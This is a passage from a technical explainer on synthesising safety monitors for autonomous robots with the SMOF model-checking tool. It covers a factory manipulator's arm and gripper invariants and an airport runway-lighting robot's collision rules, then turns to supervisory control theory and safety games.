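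- **Arm folding:** AG(EF(*arm folded*)), for the same work.

In this model the minimum cruising speed lies below the margin, so it divides speed class 0 in two.

Under generic permissiveness, SMOF finds one minimal strategy, which uses both interventions. Under the task requirements, it finds that strategy and a second one that uses only the brake. The table lists the states the robot can go to next:

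| Current state | No monitor | Brake and lock | Brake only |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | F0, F1, E0, E1 | no intervention | no intervention |
| E0 | F0, F1, E0, E1 | no intervention | no intervention |
| F1 | F0, F1, F2, E0, E1, E2 | lock: F0, F1, F2 | brake: F0, F1, E0, E1 |
| E1 | F0, F1, F2, E0, E1, E2 | brake: F0, F1, E0, E1 | brake: F0, F1, E0, E1 |
| F2 | F1, F2, E1, E2 | lock: F1, F2 | unreachable |
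| E2 | E2 | unreachable | unreachable |

With both interventions, a robot that speeds up with its arm folded goes from F0 to F1, where the monitor locks the arm. It can then continue to F2 and stay there indefinitely. To use its arm again, it must slow down through F1 to F0, where the monitor releases the lock. A robot that speeds up with its arm extended goes from E0 to E1, where the monitor brakes. From there it can slow down to E0 or fold its arm. The robot can therefore get from any of the five non-catastrophic states to any other.

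With the brake alone, the monitor has to brake in F1 as well, because waiting until the arm extends could be too late. The robot can move freely among F0, F1, E0 and E1, but it can never enter F2.

The generic formula AG(EF(F2)) therefore fails, but all four task requirements hold, because the robot can satisfy them in F0 and E0. Masson summarises the requirements as being able to reach these two states, but they are slightly stronger than that. A robot with locked brakes can still fold and extend its arm, so it can reach both F0 and E0, but it fails the cruising requirement.

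The early version of the tool in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* found three strategies for these states because its simpler model of braking also allowed the monitor to brake in F2. In the later model, only the lock is valid there, because a robot in F2 cannot have been below the margin one step earlier.

With the brake-only strategy, the monitor never interferes with the arm, so the robot can keep handling objects even while the monitor is braking. The designers also don't have to build a reliable arm lock. Masson notes that a new intervention can be expensive, because it may require a new actuator, a more dependable version of an existing one, or new software that meets a high safety standard.

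How much the strategy restricts the robot depends on the speed limit for driving with the arm extended, and the team's papers are hard to reconcile on this limit. In the 2018 model, the minimum cruising speed is below the limit, so the robot can cruise without exceeding it. The 2014 paper, however, introduces the invariant by saying that the base may move only very slowly while the arm is extended. It also sets two higher speed limits, one for driving with a box on the base and one for all driving.

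If that order of limits still applies, the brake-only strategy always holds the robot to the lowest of the three, even with its arm folded and its base empty. The robot could then never drive fast enough to trigger the rules that protect a box on the base. In 2014 the team called a milder restriction, which kept the robot below the box limit even without a box, "clearly not acceptable".

If the engineers had set the minimum cruising speed above the arm's limit, the robot could cruise safely only in F2. The brake-only strategy would then fail AG(EF(*cruise*)), and both definitions would give the same single minimal strategy. The second strategy exists only because the engineers stated that the robot does not need to drive faster than the arm's limit. If they are wrong, the test of the merged models will reveal the loss only if another model still requires the higher speeds.

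### The tilted box

The boxes have open tops, so parts can fall out if the gripper tilts one too far. The invariant is that a gripped box must not tilt beyond an angle α₀. In Masson's first account, the model divides the angle into three classes (low, in the margin and too steep) and gives the gripper three positions (closed and empty, open, and closed on a box). Of the nine combinations, only "too steep, closed on a box" is catastrophic.

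At first the monitor could only brake the arm's rotation, and SMOF found no strategy. The following sequence shows why:

1. The arm tilts past α₀ while the gripper is closed and empty.
2. The gripper opens.
3. The gripper closes on a box, which is now tilted too far.

During step 1 the robot is only in safe states, where the monitor has no rules. After step 2 it is in a warning state, but the accident can now happen without the arm turning, so braking the arm cannot prevent it. Relaxing permissiveness would not have helped, because no safe strategy existed in the first place.

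The team's first remedy was to weaken the safety requirement. The industrial partner explained that a fall in the storage area is not very dangerous, because the parts would fall from a low height. The team therefore changed the invariant to forbid excessive tilting only outside that area.

The second remedy was to let the monitor lock the gripper so that it cannot close. When the gripper is open and the angle is in the margin or too steep, the monitor locks it, which blocks step 3. When the gripper holds a box and the angle enters the margin, the monitor brakes the arm. The resulting strategy satisfies the original invariant, so the designers don't have to make an exception for the storage area.

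The sources appear to disagree about whether SMOF could find this strategy without task requirements. The 2018 paper reports that synthesis with the gripper lock failed under generic permissiveness. It succeeded after the team replaced the generic formulas with a requirement for one task, carrying a box at a low angle. But in chapter 2 of her thesis, Masson reports that Machin's earlier work had already produced a single strategy with the lock, and she mentions no task requirement.

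The thesis's fifth chapter explains most of the discrepancy. When Masson returns to the invariant there, she says she is using a different model. It contains the angle, a variable for whether a box is present, and the distance between the gripper's fingers, which the first model did not include. For this model, the generic requirement yields a safe strategy but none that is also permissive, while the carrying requirement yields one that is both and combines the brake and the lock. Her description closely matches the 2018 paper's, so the 2018 result probably comes from this model too.

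The positive result for the nine-state model is easy to check by hand. The lock never prevents the gripper from opening, and neither intervention prevents the arm from returning to a low angle. The robot can therefore always get back to the state in which the angle is low and the gripper is open. From there it can reach the other seven non-catastrophic states:

- It can close the gripper on nothing and then tilt the arm as far as it likes.
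- It can tilt the arm with the gripper open, although the monitor then keeps the gripper from closing on a box.
- It can grip a box at a low angle and then tilt it into the margin, where the monitor brakes the arm.

The brake's precondition also holds, because the lock ensures that a gripped box can enter the margin only from a low angle. The strategy is therefore safe and universally permissive in this model.

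The task requirement made a solution possible in one model of the hazard, but another model with the same two interventions had a solution without this requirement. This is weaker evidence for the task-based method than the 2018 paper suggests, since the engineers could also have solved the problem by choosing simpler variables.

The comparison does suggest a different argument for task requirements. The ability to carry a box at a low angle means the same thing in both models, but the later model has up to 18 combinations of values, 15 of them non-catastrophic, compared with eight in the first. Generic permissiveness protects each of these states separately, so a more detailed model gives a strategy more ways to fail. Some of the added states, such as a particular finger distance at a steep angle, may be useless. This is probably why the generic requirement failed, although confirming it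 would require the list of states that the safe strategy lost.

### The prohibited zone

For the prohibited zone, the monitor can only bring the robot to a full stop, and this works only if the monitor triggers it as soon as the robot gets close. The task requirements are AG(EF(*move*)) and AG(EF(*stop*)), and SMOF finds no strategy that satisfies both.

The problem is the same as under generic permissiveness. The robot stops beside the zone and the monitor never releases it, so EF(*move*) is false in that state and AG(EF(*move*)) is false too.

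Releasing the stop would not solve the problem. The model does not include the direction the robot is facing, so a robot that sets off from beside the zone might drive straight in. The monitor could not rely on a second stop, because the robot would not have just arrived from far away. To keep AG(EF(*move*)), the designers would need another intervention, perhaps one that blocked movement towards the zone but let the robot back away.

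The team assumed that no other intervention was available and relaxed the requirement for moving to EF(*move*), but kept the requirement for stopping as AG(EF(*stop*)). SMOF then returned one strategy, which stops the robot whenever it gets close and leaves it there until an operator comes. EF(*move*) holds because the robot can set off from its starting position, and AG(EF(*stop*)) holds because the robot is always either stopped or able to stop.

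Masson admits that this restriction can seem drastic but considers it reasonable, because a controller that brings the robot this close to a prohibited zone is probably faulty and should not start driving again by itself. Her argument is weaker if the robot's normal routes run near the zone, because a small navigation error could then end the mission.

This strategy was already possible under generic simple permissiveness. The benefit of task-based permissiveness is that its relaxed formula specifies moving as the ability that an intervention may end.

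It is also unclear whether this result belongs to the factory robot. The 2018 paper presents the invariant as one of the KUKA robot's and says that parts of its workspace are off limits. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* and Masson's thesis both list it under the runway robot, made by the company Sterela. Both robots may need such a rule, and the model would look the same for either. But if the team borrowed the example from the runway robot, task requirements changed the results for only two of the factory robot's own invariants.

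### What the team compared

| Invariant and interventions | Generic universal permissiveness | Task-based permissiveness | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm extended at speed; brake and arm lock | One minimal strategy, using both | The same strategy and one using only the brake | With the brake only: driving above the arm's speed limit, even with the arm folded |
| Tilted box; arm brake and gripper lock | None in the model with finger distance; one in the nine-state model | One in the model with finger distance, using both | Gripping a box while the arm is tilted |
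| Prohibited zone; full stop | None | None at full strength; one after relaxing "move" to EF(*move*) | Moving again after an intervention, until an operator comes |

The team compared whether a strategy exists, which interventions it uses and which states the robot loses. For the combination of brake and arm lock, the 2014 tool reported three states with an intervention, none with both at once, and one state in which the robot could not remain.

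The brake-only strategy looks simpler by such counts, since it needs rules for two states instead of three and uses one kind of intervention instead of two. It also makes one state, F2, unreachable. But the counts weight every state equally, so losing F2 makes the same difference to them whether the robot would never drive that fast or would do so for most of the day.

None of these measures shows how much work the robot gets done. As an invented example, suppose the arm's speed limit is 0.5 m/s, the margin starts at 0.4 m/s and the minimum cruising speed is 0.3 m/s. If the robot can drive at 1 m/s with its arm folded, a 60-metre trip takes 60 seconds under the strategy with both interventions. Under the brake-only strategy, a robot that stays just below the margin needs about 150 seconds. If the robot never drives faster than 0.3 m/s, the trip takes 200 seconds under either strategy. SMOF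 accepts both strategies in both cases because the task requirements are the same.

The team did not measure how often each monitor would intervene either. The brake-only monitor brakes every time the speed enters the margin, even if the arm is folded. The other monitor only locks the arm in that situation, which affects the robot only if it tries to extend the arm. Which one interrupts the robot more depends on how the controller drives.

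The published comparison also contains no data on accidents or near misses. The evidence for the strategies' safety is the model checker's proof, which depends on the assumptions about sensors, brakes and margins. According to the 2014 paper, the team had not yet applied the method to real and complete systems, and the 2018 comparison reports only synthesis results. A test on the robot could introduce faults, such as a controller that extends the arm while driving fast, and record whether the monitor reacts in time. It could also measure how long a day's deliveries take under each strategy.

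## An airport robot and what to do when no strategy exists

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that airports measure the brightness of their runway lights every month. If the lights do not meet its requirements, aircraft are not allowed to use the airfield. People currently take the measurements, usually between 1 and 4 a.m., and repeatedly facing intense lights in the dark can strain their eyes. The French company Sterela is developing a robot to do this work, and Masson applied SMOF to it while its design could still change.

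The robot is a four-wheeled platform with a light sensor on an arm that sticks out to the right. According to LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela*, the sensor passes 15–20 cm above the lights. The lights are also obstacles, so the robot works very close to things it must not hit. An operator supervises the mission on a tablet from the end of the runway and cannot see the robot.

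### From 1,623 deviations to four invariants

The hazard analysis started from five use cases with 24 conditions and five sequence diagrams with 47 messages. Applying the guide words to these gave 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 226 had a concrete meaning for this robot and 97 could cause some harm. They led to ten highly critical hazards.

In one deviation, the operator loads the wrong map and the robot plans a route through a prohibited zone. The recommendations from the analysis are to mark the zones on the ground, so the robot can detect them even with a wrong map, and to have the monitor track the robot's distance from them.

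Operating rules and mechanical design handle six of the hazards, and the monitor handles the other four: excessive speed, a runway that nobody can clear, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

The analysis also changed the plan for emergency landings. Originally the robot was to drive itself off the runway. To rely on this, Sterela would have had to certify everything the manoeuvre depends on, including the navigation, the sensors, the actuators and the battery. The robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power on the way. In the new plan, the operator fetches the robot, and the monitor only has to stop it if it can no longer report its position.

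The models for speed, lost communication and prohibited zones are small, and their strategies are straightforward. Collision took far more work.

### Getting close to the lights

Masson assumed that the robot is not to blame if something runs into it from behind, as in a car accident, so the monitor only has to watch the front and the sides. However, the robot steers with all four wheels and can turn on the spot, so it could touch an object just behind it. Two more invariants therefore restrict its direction of travel and how sharply it can turn.

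In the original design, two laser scanners low on the platform detected obstacles but could not determine their height. The monitor therefore could not tell a runway light, which fits under the sensor arm, from a person, who does not. It would have had to keep the arm away from every obstacle, and the robot could not have measured anything. The team added a lidar, another laser scanner, to the arm. If a low scanner detects something and the lidar above it does not, the obstacle is low.

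The model also assumes that low obstacles never move. Without this assumption, no safe strategy would let the robot drive close to them.

To keep the first model simple, Masson reduced the surroundings to one obstacle at a single point. The model divides the obstacle's position into six classes from left to right (*x*) and three from front to back (*y*). It also records whether the robot is moving and, on the right-hand side only, whether the obstacle is high or low. This gives 54 combinations. In the two catastrophic ones, the robot is moving and either any obstacle touches the platform or a high one touches the sensor arm. Contact with a stationary robot is not considered catastrophic, because the operator must be able to walk up and touch it.

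At first, the monitor could intervene only with a full stop, and SMOF found no strategy that was both safe and permissive. Without the permissiveness requirements, it found a safe strategy that stops the robot whenever any obstacle gets close, so the robot would stop at the first light and stay there.

This was the first robot the team had encountered that has to work in warning states. It has to stay in them, with a light under its sensor arm, while the monitor blocks the last step to a collision.

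Masson and Sterela's engineers therefore designed a second intervention, which limits how far the robot can turn to the right:

`VAR restrict_right_curve: Interv(type=0, TRUE, next(x)!=x-1);`

The static precondition, `type=0`, means the obstacle is low. The effect is that *x* does not decrease, so an obstacle on the right gets no closer to the platform. This is enough for a light, which stands still, so the gap can only shrink if the robot steers towards it. It would not be enough for a person, who can walk into the robot's path. It took several rounds of discussion to find an intervention that prevented the collision and was reliable enough to build.

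| Sensors | Interventions | Safe strategy | Can the robot measure lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low scanners | Full stop | Stop for every obstacle | No |
| Two low scanners and a lidar | Full stop | Stop for every obstacle | No |
| Two low scanners and a lidar | Full stop and limit on right turns | Stop for high obstacles, limit right turns for low ones | Yes |

With both interventions, SMOF returned a single strategy that was safe and permissive. It applies the full stop in 14 of the model's 16 warning states. In the other two, the robot is moving with a low obstacle near the sensor arm, and the monitor limits right turns.

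The monitor therefore intervenes continuously while the robot measures lights. This prevents the robot from turning towards the lights, which hardly limits it when it is following a straight line of them. A simple count of interventions would therefore make the monitor look much more restrictive than it is.

### From 16 warning states to 94

A real runway can have several obstacles at once, and a wall or a vehicle does not fit into a single point. Masson therefore built a second model, which divides the robot's surroundings into five zones and records what is in each:

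| Zone | Location | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| *z1* | In front and on the left | Empty; occupied, height unknown |
| *z2* | In front on the right | Empty; at least one high obstacle; low obstacles only |
| *z3* | Further to the right | No high obstacle; at least one high obstacle |
| *z4* | The platform itself | Empty; in contact with an obstacle |
| *z5* | Beside the platform, under the sensor arm | Empty; at least one high obstacle; low obstacles only |

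The zones were harder to model than coordinates. Continuity of coordinates ensures that an obstacle passes through a nearby position before it touches the robot. For zones, Masson had to add a constraint that an obstacle cannot appear at the platform if the platform and all the zones next to it were empty one step earlier. She also added variables that record what was in a zone when the robot stopped, so that she could require that low obstacles neither appear nor vanish while the robot is at rest.

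The five zones and the speed have 144 combinations of values, of which 48 are catastrophic. SMOF classed 94 of the remaining 96 as warning states. In the two safe states, every zone is empty and the robot is either moving or at rest.

With four possible rules for each warning state, the number of candidate strategies rises from 4¹⁶ to 4⁹⁴, about 3.9 × 10⁵⁶. This model was too large for SMOF's superset variant, and the fast variant returned nothing after four minutes. Masson attributes the empty result to the full stop's sequential precondition.

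She then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the result for the single obstacle:

`full_stop := z1=1 | z2=1 | z3=1 | z4=1 | z5=1;`

`restrict_right_curve := z2=2 | z5=2;`

The monitor stops the robot if any zone contains a high obstacle or one of unknown height, and limits right turns if *z2* or *z5* contains only low obstacles. Both interventions can be active at once, for example when a person is on the left and a light is in front on the right. Stopping alone would not be enough then, because the light may be closer than the robot's braking distance.

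NuSMV confirmed that this strategy is safe and universally permissive. The model checker could handle the model, but the tool failed because there were too many strategies to choose from.

The two lines of code also suggest why the search was so much harder than necessary. SMOF chooses a rule for each of the 94 warning states separately, whereas the handwritten strategy depends only on what is in each zone. A zone can be occupied in seven ways, one each for *z1*, *z3* and *z4*, and two each for *z2* and *z5*. A search that assigned interventions to these seven conditions would have only 4⁷ = 16,384 candidates, including the handwritten strategy. If this search found nothing, a strategy might still exist, because a solution might need rules that depend on combinations of zones. Masson suggests heuristic search for large models but leaves the problem unsolved.

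The permissiveness result also depends on the model's assumption that an obstacle in *z1*, whose height the monitor cannot determine, can go away while the robot waits. This is reasonable for a pedestrian but not for a runway light. If the robot drifts until a runway light is in front of it on the left, the monitor will stop it, and the robot will be stuck until the operator comes, even though AG(EF(*s*)) holds in the model for every non-catastrophic state *s*.

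### Two kinds of failure and four remedies

The tool missed a solution for the realistic collision model. In other cases, a conclusive search shows that no solution exists, and Masson distinguishes two reasons. Either no strategy is safe, because every candidate leaves a path to a catastrophic state, or some strategies are safe but none is also permissive.

Engineers can find out why no strategy exists by removing all the permissiveness requirements and running the search again. If a strategy appears, the permissiveness requirements were the obstacle, as with the full stop on the runway. If the search still returns nothing, the interventions cannot prevent the accident. This happened with the tilted box when the monitor could only brake the factory robot's arm.

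There are four things the engineers can change, and after any change they have to run the synthesis again.

| What to change | Example | If no strategy is safe | If no safe strategy is permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Add a lidar to tell lights from people | Can help | Can help |
| Interventions | Add a limit on right turns | Can help | Can help |
| Safety requirement | Allow a steep tilt in the storage area | Can help | May help, because the monitor has less to prevent |
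| Permissiveness requirement | Stop requiring speeds the robot does not need | Cannot help | Can help |

If a monitor cannot distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one, it has to intervene in both. Better sensors let it intervene only when it must. But a new variable changes the set of states, so the engineers have to rebuild the model and redefine the catastrophic states. A tool cannot do this, because the choice depends on which sensors this robot has and what they can measure.

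An intervention can remove too few transitions, so that a path to an accident remains, or too many, so that the robot can no longer reach states it needs. A program can work out from the model which transitions a strategy has to remove, but engineers have to determine whether they can build a device that removes them.

Engineers can weaken the **safety requirement** by reclassifying some catastrophic states as acceptable, or by redefining the classes. In Masson's example, a rule that the robot must never exceed 10 km/h becomes a rule that it must not exceed 12 km/h in a restricted area. She leaves this choice entirely to experts, because it affects the safety of the whole system.

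Masson would usually rather weaken the permissiveness requirement than compromise safety. One way to do this is to use the task-based requirements from *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*. They would not have made the full stop on the runway acceptable, because measuring lights is the robot's main task and any sensible list of required tasks would include it.

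Sometimes one change is not enough, as with the runway robot, which needed both the lidar and the limit on right turns. The lidar would let the monitor recognise a light, but without the turn limit the monitor could only respond by stopping. The turn limit is effective only for low obstacles, so the monitor needed the lidar to determine when the limit was sufficient.

The changes also extend well beyond the monitor, since Sterela would have to pay for an additional sensor and a new steering function, both reliable enough for safety use. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring*, the team's conference paper on this robot, uses the case to illustrate how safety affects the development of an autonomous system. The changes would probably have been much harder to make if the company had applied the method to a finished robot.

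### Finding the lost states and the rules responsible

Originally, when a safe strategy was not permissive, SMOF reported only that it had failed. Masson therefore wrote a two-stage diagnosis tool for such strategies.

In the first stage, NuSMV checks EF(*s*) for every non-catastrophic state *s* and then AG(EF(*s*)) for each state that passes. Masson calls failures of either check the strategy's permissiveness deficiencies.

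The second stage looks for the rules responsible. For each lost state *s*, the tool goes through every warning state *w* and every combination *i* of the interventions that the strategy applies there, and checks

`EF(w & i) → EF(w & i & EX(EF(s)))`

EX refers to a possible next state, so the formula holds if the robot can never be in *w* with *i* active, or if it can be there and then reach *s* from a possible next state. If the formula fails, the tool reports that no path leads from *w*, with *i* active, to *s*.

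The EX matters when *s* and *w* are the same state. Suppose the robot is moving close to a prohibited zone and the monitor applies the full stop. EF(*s*) counts the present state, so without the EX it would hold even though the stop forces the robot out of that state at the next step and the robot can never return.

Masson tried the tool on the runway robot with the full stop as its only intervention and a strategy that applies it whenever an obstacle is nearby.

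1. EF(*s*) fails for the states that satisfy `z4=0 & z5=2 & v=1`. In these states the robot is moving, nothing is touching the platform, and there is a light under the sensor arm. This is exactly what the robot does when it measures lights.
2. AG(EF(*s*)) fails for 89 states, out of the 96 that are not catastrophic.
3. The second stage produces a list of missing paths. According to the first entry, if the robot is at rest with the stop active and a light in *z2* or *z5*, it has no path to any state in which it is at rest with both of these zones empty. It also has no path to any state in which it is moving with *z4* and *z5* empty.

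This happens because the light cannot move away from the robot, and the monitor keeps the robot stopped, so it cannot move away from the light. The diagnosis identifies both the lost task and the rule that causes the loss. Masson concludes that the loss is unacceptable and that the monitor needs another intervention. She says the tool would have saved several rounds of modelling, although she ran it only after finding the solution by hand.

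For the factory robot's brake-only strategy, the tool reports that the robot can no longer move at high speed with its arm folded. Masson would accept that loss and change the permissiveness requirement. The engineer has to decide whether a loss is acceptable, but the tool identifies which loss to consider.

The second stage needs far fewer checks than a search for strategies. With 89 lost states, 94 warning states, and two possibilities for a single intervention (active or not), it needs at most 89 × 94 × 2 = 16,732 checks. This number still grows quickly with larger models, because they have more lost states and more warning states. Masson expects the tool to scale badly.

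Results of this size are also hard to read. SMOF normally prints a strategy as a list of warning state numbers, and one strategy for the zones model listed 82. Masson therefore passes the output to Z3, a program that simplifies logical formulas, which reduced this list to seven short conditions on the zones and the speed. For the diagnosis, the tool also groups warning states that lose the same states, which condensed the results for the 89 lost states into six statements about missing paths.

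The diagnosis has two weaknesses. The engineer has to supply a strategy, and Masson acknowledges that SMOF may return many safe, non-permissive strategies with no indication of which is most promising.

The diagnosis can also implicate a harmless rule. For the brake-only strategy, the tool reports braking in the margin both when the arm is folded and when it is extended. But the strategy that restores permissiveness replaces only the folded-arm rule and still brakes when the arm is extended. The extended-arm rule is reported because the formula tests what the robot can reach later under all the rules together. A rule therefore fails the test if the robot must pass through the harmful rule afterwards.

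### Suggesting an intervention

If the engineers decide they need a new intervention, they still have to invent it. Masson proposes deriving candidates from the model. She starts with what she calls "magical" interventions, which remove only the transition from a warning state to a catastrophic one. A strategy made of such interventions would not otherwise restrict what the robot can do.

Magical interventions are usually impossible to build. For the factory robot's tilted box, one would have to prevent the angle from becoming too steep at the same moment as the gripper closes on a box, while allowing either change on its own, which would require precise joint control of two independent mechanisms. The method therefore splits each magical intervention into simpler ones that each control a single variable. These remove more transitions than necessary, but engineers may be able to build them.

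In the nine-state model of the box, the angle *a* is low (0), in the margin (1) or too steep (2). The gripper *g* is closed and empty (0), open (1) or closed on a box (2). The only catastrophic state is *a* = 2, *g* = 2. Masson assumed that the monitor had no interventions and worked through the method by hand:

1. There are three warning states: *a* = 1 with the gripper open, *a* = 2 with the gripper open, and *a* = 1 with a box in the gripper.
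2. In each of them, the magical intervention has the effect `next(a)!=2 | next(g)!=2`. Splitting it gives one candidate for the angle and one for the gripper, or six in total.
3. The method rewrites each effect as a change from the current value. Where *a* = 1, `next(a)!=2` means that the angle must not increase. Where *a* is already 2, it means that the angle must change, so the arm has to turn back.
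4. Candidates with the same effect become one intervention. This leaves four.

| Candidate | Where it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brake the arm | Angle in the margin, gripper open or holding a box | `next(a)!=a+1` |
| Lock the gripper | Gripper open, angle in the margin or too steep | `next(g)!=g+1` |
| Turn the arm back | Gripper open, angle too steep | `next(a)!=a` |
| Open the gripper | Gripper holding a box, angle in the margin | `next(g)!=g` |

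With these four candidates, SMOF found eight strategies that were safe and permissive. Each of the three warning states has two candidates that prevent the accident, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

An engineer can shorten the list by first reviewing the candidate interventions, deleting any that nobody could build and adding sequential preconditions to those that take time to work. A moving arm has inertia, so the monitor can brake it in time only if the angle has just entered the margin. Similarly, it can turn the arm back only if the angle has just become too steep. But the gripper can open after the arm has been tilted for a while, when neither intervention is reliable, so only the lock remains in both states with an open gripper. When the gripper holds a box, the monitor can still brake the arm or open the gripper, so two strategies remain.

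One strategy brakes the arm and locks the gripper, which the team had already arrived at through its own design work. The other also locks the gripper, but if a box tilts into the margin, it opens the gripper and drops the box. This satisfies the invariant, which only limits how far a gripped box can tilt. But the invariant was supposed to stop parts from falling on people, and the monitor would now be causing this. Masson notes that the strategy would conflict with another invariant, that the robot must not drop a box. If the engineers had not written that invariant down, only someone reading the strategy would notice the problem.

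Masson published the diagnosis tool, a Python program, with SMOF, but the method for suggesting interventions exists only as algorithms on paper. LAAS-CNRS likewise lists the diagnosis as an addition to SMOF but describes the suggestions as work the team has studied.

There is also less evidence for the suggestions. Masson tested them on two small models with solutions she already knew, the box and the factory robot's arm. On the arm, they led back to the arm lock. The method does not guarantee that the candidates can be built or will be sufficient, since single-variable interventions may still remove too many transitions.

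The limit on right turns, which took the team several attempts to design, would be a harder test. Masson does not report trying it, but her rules do produce it from the single-obstacle model. In the relevant warning state, the robot is moving and has a light under its sensor arm (*x* = 3). In the neighbouring catastrophic state, the light touches the platform (*x* = 2). Reaching that state would require *x* to fall by one, so the candidate's effect is `next(x)!=x-1`, and it applies only when the obstacle is low. This is the intervention the team designed by hand. The rules would also produce some useless candidates, such as preventing a low obstacle from becoming a high one, which an engineer would have to delete.

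The zones model would be harder. A zone's contents do not move up or down a scale one step at a time, so the rules for rewriting effects do not fit. Masson says such variables need different types of candidates, which she has not worked out.

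## Maximally permissive strategies in supervisory control and games

For the tilted box, SMOF found eight strategies and left the choice to the engineer. Control engineers use an older definition of permissiveness that can sometimes settle such a choice. By this definition, one strategy is more permissive than another if it allows every behaviour the other allows and at least one more. A behaviour is a sequence of steps the machine can take, so the comparison is finer than SMOF's test, which only checks which states stay reachable.

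A strategy is maximally permissive if it meets the requirements and allows every behaviour that any other acceptable strategy allows. Such a strategy need not exist, because two strategies can each allow something that the other forbids.

### Supervisors that disable events

Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control theory in the 1980s. The theory models the machine being controlled, called the plant, as an automaton whose states are linked by named events. A supervisor observes the events and determines after each one which may come next. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a motor, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a person pressing a button. If it leaves several events enabled, the plant determines which of them happens.

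*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory with a coffee machine. When a customer presses the button, the machine leaves its resting state. It can then grind and brew in any order and any number of times, until it delivers the coffee and returns to its resting state. The supervisor must restrict it to two recipes: one grind followed by two brews, or two grinds followed by three brews. Of the four events, only the button press is uncontrollable.

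| Since the button press | Events the supervisor leaves enabled |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Grind |
| One grind | Grind, brew |
| One grind, one brew | Brew |
| One grind, two brews | Deliver |
| Two grinds, fewer than three brews | Brew |
| Two grinds, three brews | Deliver |

After one grind, the supervisor allows both recipes. A supervisor that always enforced the weaker coffee would also follow the rules, but it would be less permissive.

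The resting state is marked, which means a job is complete there. A supervisor is nonblocking if the machine can still get to a marked state from every state it can reach. If a supervisor disabled all three controllable events after the second grind, the machine would never brew before grinding, but the customer would never get any coffee, so the supervisor is blocking.

If the supervisor can observe every event and at least one safe and nonblocking supervisor exists, there is exactly one maximally permissive behaviour. This is because any two safe and nonblocking supervisors can be combined into one that allows every sequence of events that either allows.

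1. Every sequence the combined supervisor allows comes from one of the two originals, so it is safe.
2. That original also allows some continuation to a marked state. The combined supervisor allows the same continuation, so it is nonblocking.
3. Neither original disables an uncontrollable event, so the combined supervisor doesn't either.

The same argument works for any number of supervisors, so combining all the acceptable ones gives the most permissive one.

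The argument fails if the supervisor cannot observe some events. Suppose a vehicle can open its door or drive off but must not drive with the door open, and the door has no sensor. One supervisor could allow only opening the door, and another only driving off. Both are safe, but a supervisor that enabled both events at the start could not detect the door opening, so it could not disable driving in time. Neither of the first two is more permissive than the other, and no safe supervisor allows both behaviours.

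Masson classifies supervisory control as a way of preventing faults, because engineers use it to generate the controller, while a safety monitor has to tolerate the faults of a controller built by other means. She cites applications to robot swarms, manufacturing robots that share a workspace, and a walking robot whose synthesised controller outperformed the earlier handwritten one.

### Nonblocking and task-based permissiveness

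In *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) give the example of a robot that must always have an exit path to a safe region but need not take it. They point out that a logic of single paths cannot express this requirement, and that the nonblocking condition, which they write as AG(EF(*Goal*)), is of the same kind. The 2018 extension of SMOF uses the same formula for a task, with *req* in place of the marked states, and so applies to monitors a condition that control engineers had long required of supervisors.

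SMOF can impose the formula separately for each task, whereas basic supervisory control theory has a single set of marked states. If an engineer marked both the kitchen and the office, nonblocking would only guarantee that the robot could always reach at least one of them.

SMOF tests the condition on a complete proposed strategy, while supervisory control enforces it during the calculation. The supervisory control algorithm starts with an automaton that combines the plant and the specification. It repeatedly removes forbidden states, states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and states with no remaining path to a marked state, until there are none left to remove. The supervisor then disables every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one. It can therefore keep the system from entering a dead end long before any danger arises, whereas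 a SMOF monitor intervenes only in warning states.

Nonblocking has the same weakness as AG(EF(*req*)), because the path to the goal may depend on events that never happen. Ware and Malik show in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* that synthesis with the nonblocking property can give undesired results. They let engineers designate some events as progressive, and they modify the property to take these events into account so that it specifies more precisely how a supervisor should complete its tasks. For a robot that has stopped in front of a pedestrian, the engineers might decide not to designate the pedestrian's departure as progressive.

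### Safety games

Computer scientists studied a similar problem in reactive synthesis, which turns a logical specification into a program that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Hausmann, Piterman and Jha observe that the two fields developed with very little contact despite their similar techniques.

Reactive synthesis treats the system and its environment as two players who move through a graph of states. In a safety game, the system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. In the following invented example, the system is a delivery robot, and the environment includes the people and forklifts around it.

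| State | Who chooses the next state | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Robot | Depot (wait), Aisle |
| Aisle | Surroundings | Dock, Junction |
| Junction | Robot | Depot, Dock, Annex, Ramp |
| Dock | Robot | Depot |
| Annex | Robot | Annex |
| Ramp | Robot | Yard |
| Yard | Surroundings | Depot, Collision |
| Collision | Nobody | Collision |

The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid a collision forever. An algorithm finds it by removing states from which the surroundings can force a loss:

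1. It removes Collision.
2. It removes Yard, because the surroundings can choose Collision from there.
3. It removes Ramp, because the robot's only move from there is to Yard.
4. It checks the other states again. At Junction, the robot can avoid Ramp. At Aisle, both of the surroundings' choices lead to states that are still in the graph. Nothing more has to go.

Depot, Aisle, Junction, Dock and Annex remain. The maximally permissive strategy allows every move that stays among these five states, so it forbids only the move from Junction to Ramp.

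This strategy is safe because it keeps the robot inside the region. It blocks the robot's own moves out of the region, and the surroundings have no moves that lead out. The strategy is also maximally permissive. If another strategy ever allowed a move out of the region, the surroundings could force a collision from the resulting state, so that strategy would not be safe. Every safe strategy therefore allows only moves that this one also allows. Shields, which correct a controller's actions, can use the same region.

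A safe strategy can still leave the robot unable to do its task. The door to Annex only opens inwards, so a robot that enters can circle there safely but never make another delivery. If Dock is the marked state, the nonblocking condition removes Annex as well. The resulting strategy is still maximally permissive, and it forbids the robot to enter Ramp or Annex.

### When the robot has to reach its goal

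Now suppose the robot must reach Dock, not just be able to reach it. It can guarantee this by driving from Depot to Aisle and, if the surroundings send it to Junction, going on to Dock.

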